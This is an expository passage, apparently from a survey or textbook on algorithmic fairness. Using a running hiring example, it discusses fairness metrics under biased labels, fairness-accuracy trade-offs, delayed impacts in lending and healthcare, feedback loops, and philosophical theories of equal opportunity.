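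Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts that a stricter version of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, but denies that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. The hiring example supports this denial, since a firm could reach parity by choosing 400 men on merit and 400 women at random. He also objects that Rosenblatt and Witter ignore path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness.

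The number of men and women the hiring firm chooses depends on which causal paths from sex it marks as unacceptable. If it marks all of them, it chooses 400 men and 400 women, the same totals it would get without a causal graph by ranking men and women separately. If it corrects for the recruiters' prejudice but not for unequal training, it chooses 444 men and 356 women. This violates demographic parity, and to calculate these numbers, the firm needs to estimate how much of the gap came from each cause.

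## Effects on accuracy and on people's later prospects

Correcting a model for prejudice in its records usually lowers its measured accuracy, a pattern that researchers call the fairness-accuracy trade-off. But accuracy here means agreement with those records, and the firm is correcting the model because it distrusts them. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, criticise research on the trade-off for assuming that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed. In some cases a correction leaves real accuracy unchanged or improves it, while accuracy measured against the records falls.

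### Accuracy measured against prejudiced labels

Suppose again that a skills test reveals which applicants are suitable, and that the 100 women the recruiters wrongly rejected are indistinguishable from the 300 they hired. A suitable man then has a 100% chance of a positive label, and a suitable woman has a 75% chance. A model that fills 800 places with as few recorded errors as possible selects the 500 suitable men first and then 300 of the 400 suitable women.

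The firm could instead require equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates measured against the old labels. With 800 places, both rates are 8/9, and the model chooses about 444 men and 356 women. A firm that knew the true labels would get the same numbers.

| | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Men chosen | 500 | 444 |
| Women chosen | 300 | 356 |
| Recorded true positive rate, men | 100% | 89% |
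| Recorded true positive rate, women | 75% | 89% |
| Accuracy, judged by the labels | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy, judged by suitability | 95% | 95% |

With or without the constraint, the model chooses 800 suitable people and turns away 100, so both versions are equally accurate about who is suitable. The constrained version is worse only when judged by the labels.

Equal opportunity counts as a bias-preserving metric, yet here it has undone the recruiters' prejudice without any estimate of how much there was. This works because the 300 women the recruiters hired are a fair sample of the 400 suitable ones, so a true positive rate calculated from the 300 is also right for the 400. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that this holds for any data set, provided that the bias deletes or mislabels a group's positive cases at random.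 The perfect classifier used to define a bias-preserving metric is impossible here because nothing in the files distinguishes the women the recruiters hired from the suitable women they rejected.

If something does distinguish the suitable women who were rejected from those who were accepted, enforcing equal opportunity corrects nothing. Suppose the recruiters rejected exactly those 100 suitable women who had taken a career break. A model with data on career breaks reproduces every label and chooses 500 men and 300 women. Its recorded true positive rate is 100% for both sexes, so it satisfies equal opportunity while preserving all of the recruiters' prejudice. Real recruiters probably fall between these two cases, marking down women in general and some women more than others.

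### Blum and Stangl's theorem

The formal version of this result is a theorem by Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that there is a best possible rule for predicting the true label from a person's features, and that it selects the same share of both groups. The rule is wrong at random for a proportion η of people in each group. The disadvantaged group makes up a proportion r of the population, and only its data are biased. The bias can take two forms:

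- Under-representation: some of the group's records are missing. A share β₊ of its positive cases and a share β₋ of its negative cases remain.
- Labelling bias: a proportion ν of its remaining positive cases carry a negative label.

A training program then looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the biased data while satisfying equal opportunity on those same data. Blum and Stangl proved that, with enough data, it finds the best rule for the true labels if

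(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

When the first condition fails, rejecting everybody produces fewer recorded errors than the best rule does. When the second fails, accepting everybody does. If no records are missing, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to

2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

Suppose half of the applicants are women and the best rule is wrong 10% of the time. A model trained under equal opportunity recovers that rule as long as recruiters mislabel fewer than 89% of the qualified women. An unconstrained model stops recovering it at 44%. Beyond that point, most of the women the best rule would select have negative labels, so the model makes fewer recorded errors by rejecting all women. Under equal opportunity, it could reject all women only by rejecting all men too, which would add recorded errors because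 the men's labels are mostly right.

An intervention can lower accuracy measured against biased labels while raising accuracy measured against real suitability. Suppose the recruiters in the hiring example had turned away 60% of the suitable women, leaving 160 with positive labels, and that the firm has no limit on places. Measured against the labels, a model that rejects every woman makes 160 errors and is 92% accurate, while one that accepts every suitable person makes 240 errors and is 88% accurate. Measured against real suitability, the first model is 80% accurate and the second is 100% accurate. Requiring equal opportunity selects the second model. The groups' rates of suitability differ here, which the theorem doesn't allow, but the result still holds because the skills test makes no mistakes.

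In general, though, the assumption of equal rates matters. If the best rule makes errors and the groups really differ, it may not satisfy equal opportunity even on true labels. In that case, no amount of data will lead a constrained program to the best rule. Blum and Stangl accept that equal rates are unrealistic in some settings, but consider them plausible for crimes that groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates.

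Equalized odds recovers the best rule when positive records are missing but not when labels are wrong, because suitable women mislabelled as unsuitable then count as false positives if they are selected. The same problem led the hiring firm in the earlier example to give places to 71 unsuitable men.

Blum and Stangl also rule out demographic parity, and they are right when records are missing. If the best rule selects half of each group and half of the women's positive cases disappear, the rule selects only a third of the women left in the data. But their claim seems mistaken when the only bias is in the labels, because changing a label doesn't change whom a rule selects. Sharma and Deshpande derive the exact conditions for demographic parity, and when no records are missing, these reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity.

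In Blum and Stangl's analysis, reweighing, which makes the disadvantaged group's positive cases count for more in training, corrects for either mislabelled or missing cases alone but can fail when both occur together. For example, suppose a quarter of a group is qualified, recruiters mislabel half of those people as unqualified, and two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining records then have a positive label, which matches the true share of qualified people, so reweighing changes nothing. By contrast, *How to be fair?* (2024) concludes that reweighing addresses selection bias (an unrepresentative sample) but not label bias.

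### Which metrics hold under which errors

Recruiters can also err in men's favour. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) analyses a firm that uses faulty data to set a cut-off score for each group, and examines whether its decisions would still satisfy the chosen fairness metric when measured on accurate data.

| Error in the data | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
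|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | Holds | Fails in general | Holds |
| Disadvantaged group's scores too low | Fails in general | Holds only if the scores of qualified people are right | Holds only if the scores of unqualified people are right |

A metric fails when an error changes who is in the group it is calculated from. Hiring unqualified men, for example, puts them among the "positives" used to calculate men's true positive rate. Demographic parity ignores labels, so label errors can't affect it, but faulty scores can. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match, so any of these errors can make it fail.

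Decisions can get worse while still satisfying a fairness metric. When a firm underestimates qualified women and enforces demographic parity or equal opportunity, it raises the cut-off for women and must then raise the cut-off for men too to satisfy the metric. As a result, it hires too few of both. Liao and Naghizadeh proved that when few people in the disadvantaged group are qualified, demographic parity is more sensitive to this problem than equal opportunity, at least for small amounts of bias.

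They checked the theory on the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, treating the recorded repayment rates as true and then lowering them for Black borrowers to simulate bias. An unconstrained lender stopped lending to Black people at fairly low levels of bias, and every fairness constraint they tried prevented this. A lender that aimed for equal false positive rates had a gap of 4 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point when the data were unbiased. On two other data sets, models with a fairness constraint sometimes predicted the original labels more accurately than unconstrained ones.

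### Experiments with truer labels

Researchers need two labels for each person to test whether fairness reduces accuracy, a biased one for training and a less biased one for checking the result. Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated such pairs in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They generated some data from scratch and made the rest by treating the COMPAS rearrest records as the truth and adding bias to them. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' selection rates.

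The fairer models were often less accurate than an ordinary model when tested against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when tested against the unbiased labels, and this advantage grew as the researchers added more bias. However, the researchers had constructed the unbiased labels so that all groups had equal base rates. When they used COMPAS records without equalising the base rates, the fairness methods reduced accuracy when the added bias was small and improved it only when the added bias was large. Whether these methods improve accuracy therefore depends on how much of the gap in recorded base rates comes from biased labels.

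The results also depend on how the training data were sampled. In another test, Wick and colleagues included fewer positive cases from the protected group in the training data. An ordinary model became unfair to that group, while models trained with reweighing or a parity penalty overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Applying the parity penalty to a large, representative sample of unlabelled people avoided both problems. For the hiring firm, this would mean checking selection rates among all current applicants, which doesn't require knowing who is suitable.

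Simulated prejudice may be simpler than real prejudice, so Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created a student dataset with real exam results and biased human predictions. Adriaensen and colleagues later tested their program on it. Lenders and Calders expected people to underrate boys because of stereotypes about laziness and immaturity, and a preliminary study confirmed this. They treat the exam result as the fair label because every student had a chance to show what they could do, unlike a rejected job applicant.

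Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used the 856 students to compare ten fairness methods. They trained models on the human predictions, with five different splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions but more accurate when measured against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased predictions did worse on the exam results, as Adriaensen and colleagues also found. This is the best evidence that the pattern occurs with real human prejudice, but it comes from one small data set, and the exam results may also be biased.

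Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, extended the approach to real data sets with little discrimination in them. They start from a numerical score, such as an exam grade, and turn it into a pass or fail. To create label bias, they compute

biased score = score − β × A × scale + noise

where A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, β sets the strength of the bias, and the scale is half the range of observed scores. If grades run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.2, members of the disadvantaged group lose two points, and those who were just above the pass mark now fail. Prejudice of this kind falls mainly on borderline cases, so it doesn't fit Blum and Stangl's assumption that every qualified person is equally likely to be mislabelled.

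Legast and colleagues also removed records from the disadvantaged group in several ways, such as at random or by dropping more of the low scorers. On unbiased test data, the models showed no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, or between treating groups equally and treating similar individuals alike. The best correction depended on the type of bias. As in the earlier experiments, they assumed that the original data were fair, so their results don't show how often real records contain this much bias.

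A firm can't easily use a fairness metric to find out what kind of bias its data has. In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018), Hinnefeld and Mammo tested six metrics on records of about 130,000 Americans, each scored for how likely the person was to sign up for a public service. To add label bias, the researchers replaced the usual threshold of 0.5 for a positive label with 0.3 for white people and 0.7 for Black people. When the groups' true rates were equal, five of the six metrics gave their worst reading when the data contained both label bias and sampling bias. With the original rates of 54% and 12%, every metric showed substantial bias before the researchers had added any, and most barely changed when they added label bias.

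### Predicting cost or illness

American hospitals and insurers have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital automatically considered patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme.

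Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the scores were calibrated for cost. But hospitals and other providers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients in these data, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care. At the programme's cut-off, Black patients therefore had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. If the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until this difference disappeared, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 18% to 47%.

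Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the label and using no fairness constraint. Black patients made up 14% of those in the top 3% of scores when the model predicted cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining cost and health reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

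A hospital that judged the new model by how well it predicted cost could have concluded that fairness had reduced its accuracy, even though the new model was better at finding sick people. The evidence on who would be selected is strong because it comes from real patients and a widely used product. The evidence on later outcomes is weaker because the researchers calculated who would have qualified but did not follow people who got help because of the change. The number of recorded conditions is also an imperfect label. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so the new model may still underestimate some patients' needs.

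### Loans and later credit scores

An accurate and equal decision can still leave people worse off later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this with a model of lending. A borrower's credit score rises if they repay and falls by a larger amount if they default. In the model, the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower needs to avoid an expected drop in score, so a lender that simply maximises profit makes only loans that raise borrowers' scores on average.

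"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the disadvantaged group's average credit score by more than unconstrained lending would, raise it by less, or lower it. The result depends on how low a score the metric makes the lender accept from that group.

In the simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Suppose a lender would normally approve 100 people in the disadvantaged group who each have a 90% chance of repaying, and parity requires it to approve another 200 who each have a 50% chance. The first 100 gain an average of 52.5 points and the other 200 lose an average of 37.5, so the group's borrowers lose 7.5 points on average.

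Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led to so much lending that Black borrowers' average score fell. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was more cautious and none of the criteria lowered that average.

The harm depends on the scores being right. If the scores understated the 200 extra borrowers' chance of repaying, and it was really 75%, parity would help them, raising their scores by about 19 points on average. Liu and colleagues proved that underestimating a group's scores widens the range of cases in which fairness criteria do well. Parity is therefore more likely to help when a score gap comes from measurement bias than when it reflects a real difference in ability to repay.

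The model follows borrowers for only one step, and a credit score is a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. Someone who keeps a home or starts a business may be glad of a loan that looked risky. The theorem and the simulation refute the idea that approving more people in a group always benefits the group, but they don't show how often real fairness constraints cause harm.

### Incentives to train

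A selection rule may also change how people behave. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury analysed this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect signal of who has trained. If employers expect few members of a group to be trained, they set a higher standard for that group. Its members then have less to gain from training, so fewer train, and the employers' expectation comes true. This can happen even if the two groups start out identical.

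Coate and Loury then added a requirement to their model that employers give both groups the better jobs at equal rates. In some cases this breaks the cycle, because training now improves the disadvantaged group's chances of getting those jobs. In others, employers meet the requirement by giving the jobs to many untrained members of the group. Training then improves a member's chances less, so few train and the stereotype persists. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.

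The hiring example can show when each outcome is likely. Suppose that training would make an applicant suitable and that the firm always prefers suitable people. The table lists how many percentage points training adds to an applicant's chance of getting a job.

| Rule | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the old decisions, 800 places | 100 | 75 |
| Equal opportunity, 800 places | 89 | 89 |
| Demographic parity, 800 places | 80 | 100 |
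| Demographic parity, 1,000 places | 100 | 83 |

Every correction gives women more reason to train than the old prejudiced decisions did, even the one that hires 100 untrained women. But a correction can weaken that incentive when very few women are trained. If only 100 of the 1,000 women were trained and the firm had to hire 500, it would hire 400 of the 900 untrained women. An untrained woman would then have a 44% chance of a job, so training would raise her chance by only 56 percentage points, less than it did under the old decisions.

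The field evidence is more encouraging than the theorem, though it concerns affirmative action by people, not fairness constraints in software. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, studied a 2003 Supreme Court ruling that let public universities in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi consider race in admissions again. Racial gaps in college entrance test scores narrowed in these states relative to others, and in Texas gaps in school grades and attendance narrowed too. Students there seem to have worked harder when they had a better chance of getting into a good university.

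*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) studies American employers that had to practise affirmative action because they held federal contracts. The Black share of their employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the first five years, and it kept growing after employers were no longer bound by the requirement. Miller argues that the rules led employers to invest in better ways of screening applicants. If so, a temporary correction can improve later decisions by improving the information behind them. Constraining a model's output doesn't by itself improve that information.

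### Models trained on their own decisions

Many firms regularly retrain their models, using recent decisions as labels. The hiring firm's first model widened the gap in selection rates from 20 points to 26. If the firm adds those decisions to its training data, the next model will learn from a wider gap. A bias-preserving metric can't detect this drift, because models are measured against the newest labels.

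*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models such a loop. Police choose between two neighbourhoods according to how much crime they have recorded in each, and they record only the crime they find while there. The paper proves that if one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the police eventually spend almost all their time in it. The remedy is to give less weight to crimes found in places the police visit often, so that the records reflect the amount of crime rather than the amount of patrolling.

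In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated many generations of models, each trained partly on the outputs of earlier ones. They used image data sets, including photographs of faces. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the original data were unbiased. When the researchers selected training examples so that each batch represented the groups properly, later models were fairer than those trained without this selection. They present the selection as a form of reparation for past discrimination.

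A one-off correction may therefore not last if the firm keeps training the model on its own decisions. The firm could slow this feedback loop by hiring a few applicants the model would reject and recording how they perform, which would give it labels that came from neither the old recruiters nor the model.

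## When a gap between groups calls for correction

The hiring firm can calculate how each intervention would change its 20-point gap, but whether the gap calls for correction depends on what the firm assumes about the applicants. Friedler and colleagues named two such assumptions, which researchers had mostly left unstated. "What you see is what you get" means that the data measure the construct, such as suitability for a job, with almost no distortion. "We're all equal" means that all groups are essentially the same in the construct, even if their data differ.

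If the data are accurate, people with similar records are similar, and a model that follows the records treats them similarly. When the records show a gap between groups, equal selection rates would then require a firm to pass over better applicants for worse ones. This supports interventions that take the records as the standard. If the groups are equal and the records still show a gap, the whole gap must be measurement error, and demographic parity is justified because equal selection rates correct for it.

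One assumption is about measurement and the other is about groups, so both can be false at once. Both are false in the hiring example, where prejudice distorted the labels and fewer women than men were suitable. Friedler and colleagues warn that equalising decisions in such cases can discriminate against the group that is actually more able, even though the records exaggerated its lead.

Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to be a policy instead of a belief. A college might think that applicants from poor families are less well prepared, attribute this to circumstances outside their control, and decide to treat the groups as equal anyway. No evidence about preparation could refute that decision. *How to be fair?* uses the phrase in a third sense, to mean that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. That assumption allows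 a gap between groups whose features differ.

### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, used the two assumptions to work out when each fairness metric is appropriate. They say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap in its decisions is larger than the gap in the construct. For yes-or-no decisions, this means

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = a) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = b)|

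where Y′ is the construct. The gap in suitability between men and women is 10 points, so a model that chooses 500 men and 300 women amplifies it. A model that chooses 444 men and 356 women does not, since its gap is about 9 points.

For Yeom and Tschantz, an assumption motivates a metric if it guarantees both that every model satisfying the metric avoids amplification and that a model predicting the construct perfectly satisfies the metric. Without the first guarantee, the metric is too lax, and without the second, it is too strict.

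Demographic parity never allows amplification, because it leaves no gap in the decisions. A model that predicts the construct perfectly satisfies parity if the groups are equal on the construct, but if they are unequal, any model that satisfies parity must make mistakes. Yeom and Tschantz proved that such a model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is at most 1 minus half the gap in the construct. For the hiring firm, that limit is 95%.

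Equalized odds is appropriate when the records are accurate, because it stops a model from widening the recorded gap, which is then also the gap in the construct. If the records are inaccurate, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still widen the gap in the construct. The model that copies the old recruiters satisfies equalized odds perfectly, but the gap in its decisions is twice the gap in suitability.

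Predictive parity places no limit on the disparity under either assumption. Suppose the firm's model chose 990 men and 10 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 990 | 10 |
| Chosen people with a positive label | 497 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| Rejected | 10 | 990 |
| Rejected people with a positive label | 3 (30%) | 295 (30%) |

Chosen men and chosen women have positive labels at nearly the same rate, as do rejected men and rejected women, so the model satisfies predictive parity almost exactly. But the rates at which it chooses men and women differ by 98 percentage points.

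These results show that equalized odds is safe when the records are accurate, but not that accurate records require it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives the example of two sections of a class, one of which wrote more papers that deserved a B. Equalizing the false positive rates would require raising grades in the stronger section or lowering them in the weaker one, and fairness seems to give no reason for either. Directly limiting the size of the gap would prevent amplification without changing any accurate grades.

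A model can also avoid amplification and still be unfair. If half of each group is suitable, a model that is right about every man and wrong about every woman selects men and women at the same rate. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an employer who deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later. Yeom and Tschantz accept that their criterion can provide evidence that a model is unfair but can't show that it is fair. They also prefer to treat a gap as a reason to investigate, since forcing it closed may leave its cause in place.

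Because neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, Yeom and Tschantz added an intermediate one. It states that a fraction α of the recorded gap reflects a real gap in the construct. The matching test is

gap in decisions ≤ α × gap in the records

Setting α to 0 gives demographic parity, and setting it to 1 allows the full recorded gap. For the hiring firm, α is 0.5, so the model is allowed a gap of up to 10 points. Setting α too high may amplify the disparity, and setting it too low reduces accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz want social research and public debate to determine α.

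### Equal potential and equal ability

The firm's α is 0.5 only if the construct is suitability at the time of application. If the construct is potential, the men and women are equal and α is 0. Hertweck and colleagues object that "we're all equal" conflates equal suitability with equal potential. Friedler and colleagues had noticed the ambiguity but set it aside because both readings lead to the same mathematics. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the moral arguments for the two readings are different.

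The argument that people shouldn't lose out because of things they aren't responsible for supports correcting both halves of the firm's gap. A woman controls neither a recruiter's prejudice nor the training that others gave her. Hertweck and colleagues point out that there is a further objection to measurement bias, based on merit. If two people can do a job equally well and a recruiter underrates one of them, the other doesn't deserve to be preferred. This objection applies to the 100 suitable women whom the firm rejected but not to the 100 who missed out on training, so the case for correcting the second group's half of the gap depends only on the argument about responsibility.

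That case also requires the unequal training to have been unjust, and not every inequality in how people develop is unjust. People's abilities partly reflect their own choices. Some philosophers also think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do no injustice to other children, even if the stories raise test scores and are more common in some cultures than in others. But choice is a less convincing explanation for gaps between whole groups. If two groups start with the same potential and members of one more often make choices that hold them back, something other than free choice has probably influenced those choices.

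Hertweck and colleagues therefore considered a more careful rule. It requires demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap comes from measurement bias or from unjust inequality in how that potential developed. They rejected this rule too, with a counterexample to each direction of the "if and only if".

### Prenatal therapy

In one hypothetical case, a severe congenital disorder causes great pain and an early death. Without pollution, everyone would be equally at risk, but discrimination has left mothers in a "green" group too poor to move away from the factories. A therapy during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines. Doctors have a model that predicts perfectly which children will be ill. It recommends the therapy more often for the green group than for the "orange" group, which violates demographic parity, and the gap is the result of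 an injustice.

Even so, Hertweck and colleagues argue that the model is perfectly fair, because nobody has any reason to prefer a different decision. Every child who would be ill gets the cure, and every other child avoids the migraines. Suppose the disorder would affect 30 of 1,000 green children and 10 of 1,000 orange ones. Equalising the treatment rates would help nobody, and doctors would have to leave 20 green children ill, give 20 healthy orange children migraines, or do some of each.

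This is a convincing counterexample, but it has three features that hiring lacks. The therapy benefits only the people who need it, there is enough for all of them, and the model makes no mistakes. Nearly every applicant wants a job, and the firm has only 800. An untrained woman whom the firm rejects would have preferred to be hired, so she has at least some complaint, even if a suitable man's is stronger.

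Hertweck and colleagues reply that many other goods don't benefit everybody either. A student may struggle at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner released on parole may reoffend and end up with a worse record. The example then applies more widely, but universities and parole boards don't have perfect predictions. If the prenatal model missed some cases, the families of those children would have a complaint. If most of those children were green, the complaint would be about unequal error rates, which demographic parity doesn't measure.

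### Flood rescue

In the other counterexample, parity seems to be owed even though no injustice caused the gap. After a flood, a model decides where to send rescue drones. Most of the orange group lives in a crowded city and most of the green group lives in the suburbs, because people mildly prefer neighbours from their own group. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so a model that maximises the number of lives saved might give orange people ten times the green group's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone equally deserves to be saved, so the groups should have equal chances.

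They concede that this example is weaker than the prenatal one and that a rescue service should balance equal chances against the number of lives saved. Equalizing chances can greatly reduce that number. Suppose 1,000 people are stranded in each area, the service can make 120 flights, and a flight saves five people in the city but only one in the suburbs. Sending every flight to the city saves 600 people. Equal chances require 20 flights to the city and 100 to the suburbs, which saves 100 people in each area, or 200 in total.

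The example also doesn't quite support parity between the green and orange groups, because the people with a complaint are those in the suburbs, whatever their group. The service could equalise the groups' chances by rescuing the city's green residents first and still abandon the suburbs, where people would have as strong a complaint as before. If they are owed anything, it is a fair chance as individuals, and parity between groups is a rough sign of whether they got it. The example does show that the kind of good at stake can give people a claim to equal chances, even without any past wrong. Nobody has to earn a rescue, whereas most people think an applicant's ability to do a job is relevant to who gets it.

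### Merit, fair opportunity and luck

Theories of equality of opportunity differ on which causes make a gap between groups acceptable. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) compares three that have influenced machine learning. Formal equality of opportunity, the merit-based view, holds that the best-qualified person should get the position. John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires equally talented and motivated people to have equal prospects, whatever family they were born into. Luck egalitarianism goes further and holds that only people's own choices should make them better or worse off, so even a lack of natural talent is bad luck that shouldn't count against them.

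The merit-based view requires more than removing the protected attribute from the data, although Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) equate the two in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. Deleting sex from the hiring firm's files would still leave 100 suitable women labelled as rejected. Khan and colleagues argue more plausibly that merit also requires measurements to be equally accurate for every group. By that standard, the firm must correct for the recruiters' prejudice.

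Khan and colleagues cite the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society where any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The merit-based view gives no grounds for objecting to this unequal training. Winning such a contest also gives people experience that helps them win the next one. If a bank gives its female staff smaller portfolios, the men will have better qualifications when a senior job comes up, and the original discrimination will look like a difference in merit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

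Under Rawls's principle, the unequal training is unjust, but the natural remedy is better training from childhood onwards, and it is too late for that when a firm is choosing among adults. Khan and colleagues explain that computer scientists have therefore reinterpreted the principle as a rule for the hiring decision itself: the firm should judge talent and motivation and ignore qualifications that reflect unequal opportunities. If talent and motivation are equally common in both groups, the firm will then select from both at equal rates. That assumption is built into the hiring example, but a real firm would have to defend it.

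Luck egalitarians need a way to compare effort between people whose circumstances differ. The economist John Roemer proposed comparing people by their rank within their own group. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. A rule that compares years directly gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Roemer's rule gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education of their sex, and may place her above Bob.

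Applied to the hiring firm's 800 places, the three views give these results:

| View | Prejudiced labels | Unequal training | Men and women chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | Correct | Leave | 444 and 356 |
| Rawls's fair opportunity | Correct | Correct, ideally through earlier training | 400 and 400, if the firm corrects when hiring |
| Luck egalitarianism | Correct | Correct, except where it reflects free choice | 400 and 400, if choice explains none of the gap |

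All three views condemn the prejudiced rejections, but only the merit-based view accepts the other 10 points of the gap. A libertarian would let the firm hire whomever it likes, but Khan and colleagues deny that this is a form of equal opportunity, because it doesn't make anything equal.

### From theories to metrics

Heidari and colleagues tried to connect such theories to metrics formally. In their framework, a person's advantage is the benefit they receive minus the benefit they deserve, and a fair model gives equally deserving people the same chances of advantage, whatever their group. Each metric corresponds to an assumption about what people deserve.

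| Metric | Assumed desert | Assumed benefit | Matching theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawls |
| Equalized odds | The label | The decision | Rawls |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The size of the error | Rawls |
| Predictive parity | The prediction | The label | Luck egalitarianism |

The mapping is most useful for exposing these assumptions. A firm that adopts equalized odds assumes that applicants deserve whatever the old recruiters decided. Equal accuracy doesn't distinguish errors that help people from errors that hurt them, so overpaying someone counts the same as underpaying them.

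The names of the theories are less helpful for choosing a metric. Rawls's theory is linked to both demographic parity and equalized odds, so accepting it doesn't settle which one to use. The link between luck egalitarianism and predictive parity is also doubtful. Heidari and colleagues' proof treats everyone the model accepts as having the same rank within their group. In the example with 990 men and 10 women, the model accepts 99% of men and 1% of women, so the people it accepts do not all have the same rank in Roemer's sense.

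They defend using a prediction to measure what people deserve by comparing it to drunk driving, where the law punishes drivers for the risk they create even if nobody gets hurt. The comparison works when people control the risk, but a woman whose predicted chance of being hired is low because recruiters were prejudiced has no control over it.

Their medical example supports equalized odds rather than demographic parity, the metric they intended it to support. They suppose that every patient deserves the right care, which means an invasive examination for those with a disease and no examination for those without it. From this they derive that sick patients should have equal chances of an examination in every group, and healthy patients equal chances of avoiding one, which is what equalized odds requires. As with the prenatal therapy, patients in every group should be equally likely to get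 appropriate treatment, but the rate of treatment can differ between groups.

### A bank that lends less often to women

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines a bank whose records show that men repaid their loans more often than women. If the bank attributes the gap to unjust social structures, Binns suggests demographic parity. If it attributes the gap to personal choices, he suggests equal calibration, which allows the groups' results to differ.

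Binns uses the example to argue that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups don't conflict in principle. If a college thinks disadvantage lowers one group's scores on an admission test by an average of 100 points, it can treat a score of 1,500 from that group like a score of 1,600 from another. This treats similar people alike while correcting for the group's disadvantage. An applicant with a higher raw score who loses a place is really disputing the college's view of what the scores measure.

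The bank's records could be misleading for two reasons. Binns treats them together, but they call for different responses. Clerks may have given men more time to pay, a measurement bias the bank can correct by applying the same deadline to everyone's record. Women may also be single parents more often, with less predictable expenses. In that case, some women really are less likely to repay, and approving the same loan could leave them in debt.

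In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023), Buijsman notes that a published decision tree for choosing metrics directs a bank that wants to help a disadvantaged group towards demographic parity, despite the risk of unaffordable loans. Buijsman starts instead from Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off most, and asks which metric has the biggest effect on the most vulnerable group. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) uses similar reasoning to favour equal false positive rates, on the grounds that other metrics had done harm by making those rates less equal. That is a reasonable response to unaffordable loans, but the rates can be equal and still high, so a bank that cares about the worst-off should also limit the rates themselves.

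### What evidence can settle

Sometimes the facts are enough to decide whether to expect equal rates. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) uses diabetes and breast cancer as examples. It treats diabetes as equally common in women and men, while 99% of breast cancer cases occur in women. A model that diagnosed breast cancer equally often in both sexes would be wrong. Evidence can also show whether clerks gave men more time to pay, or whether recruiters rejected women who could do the job.

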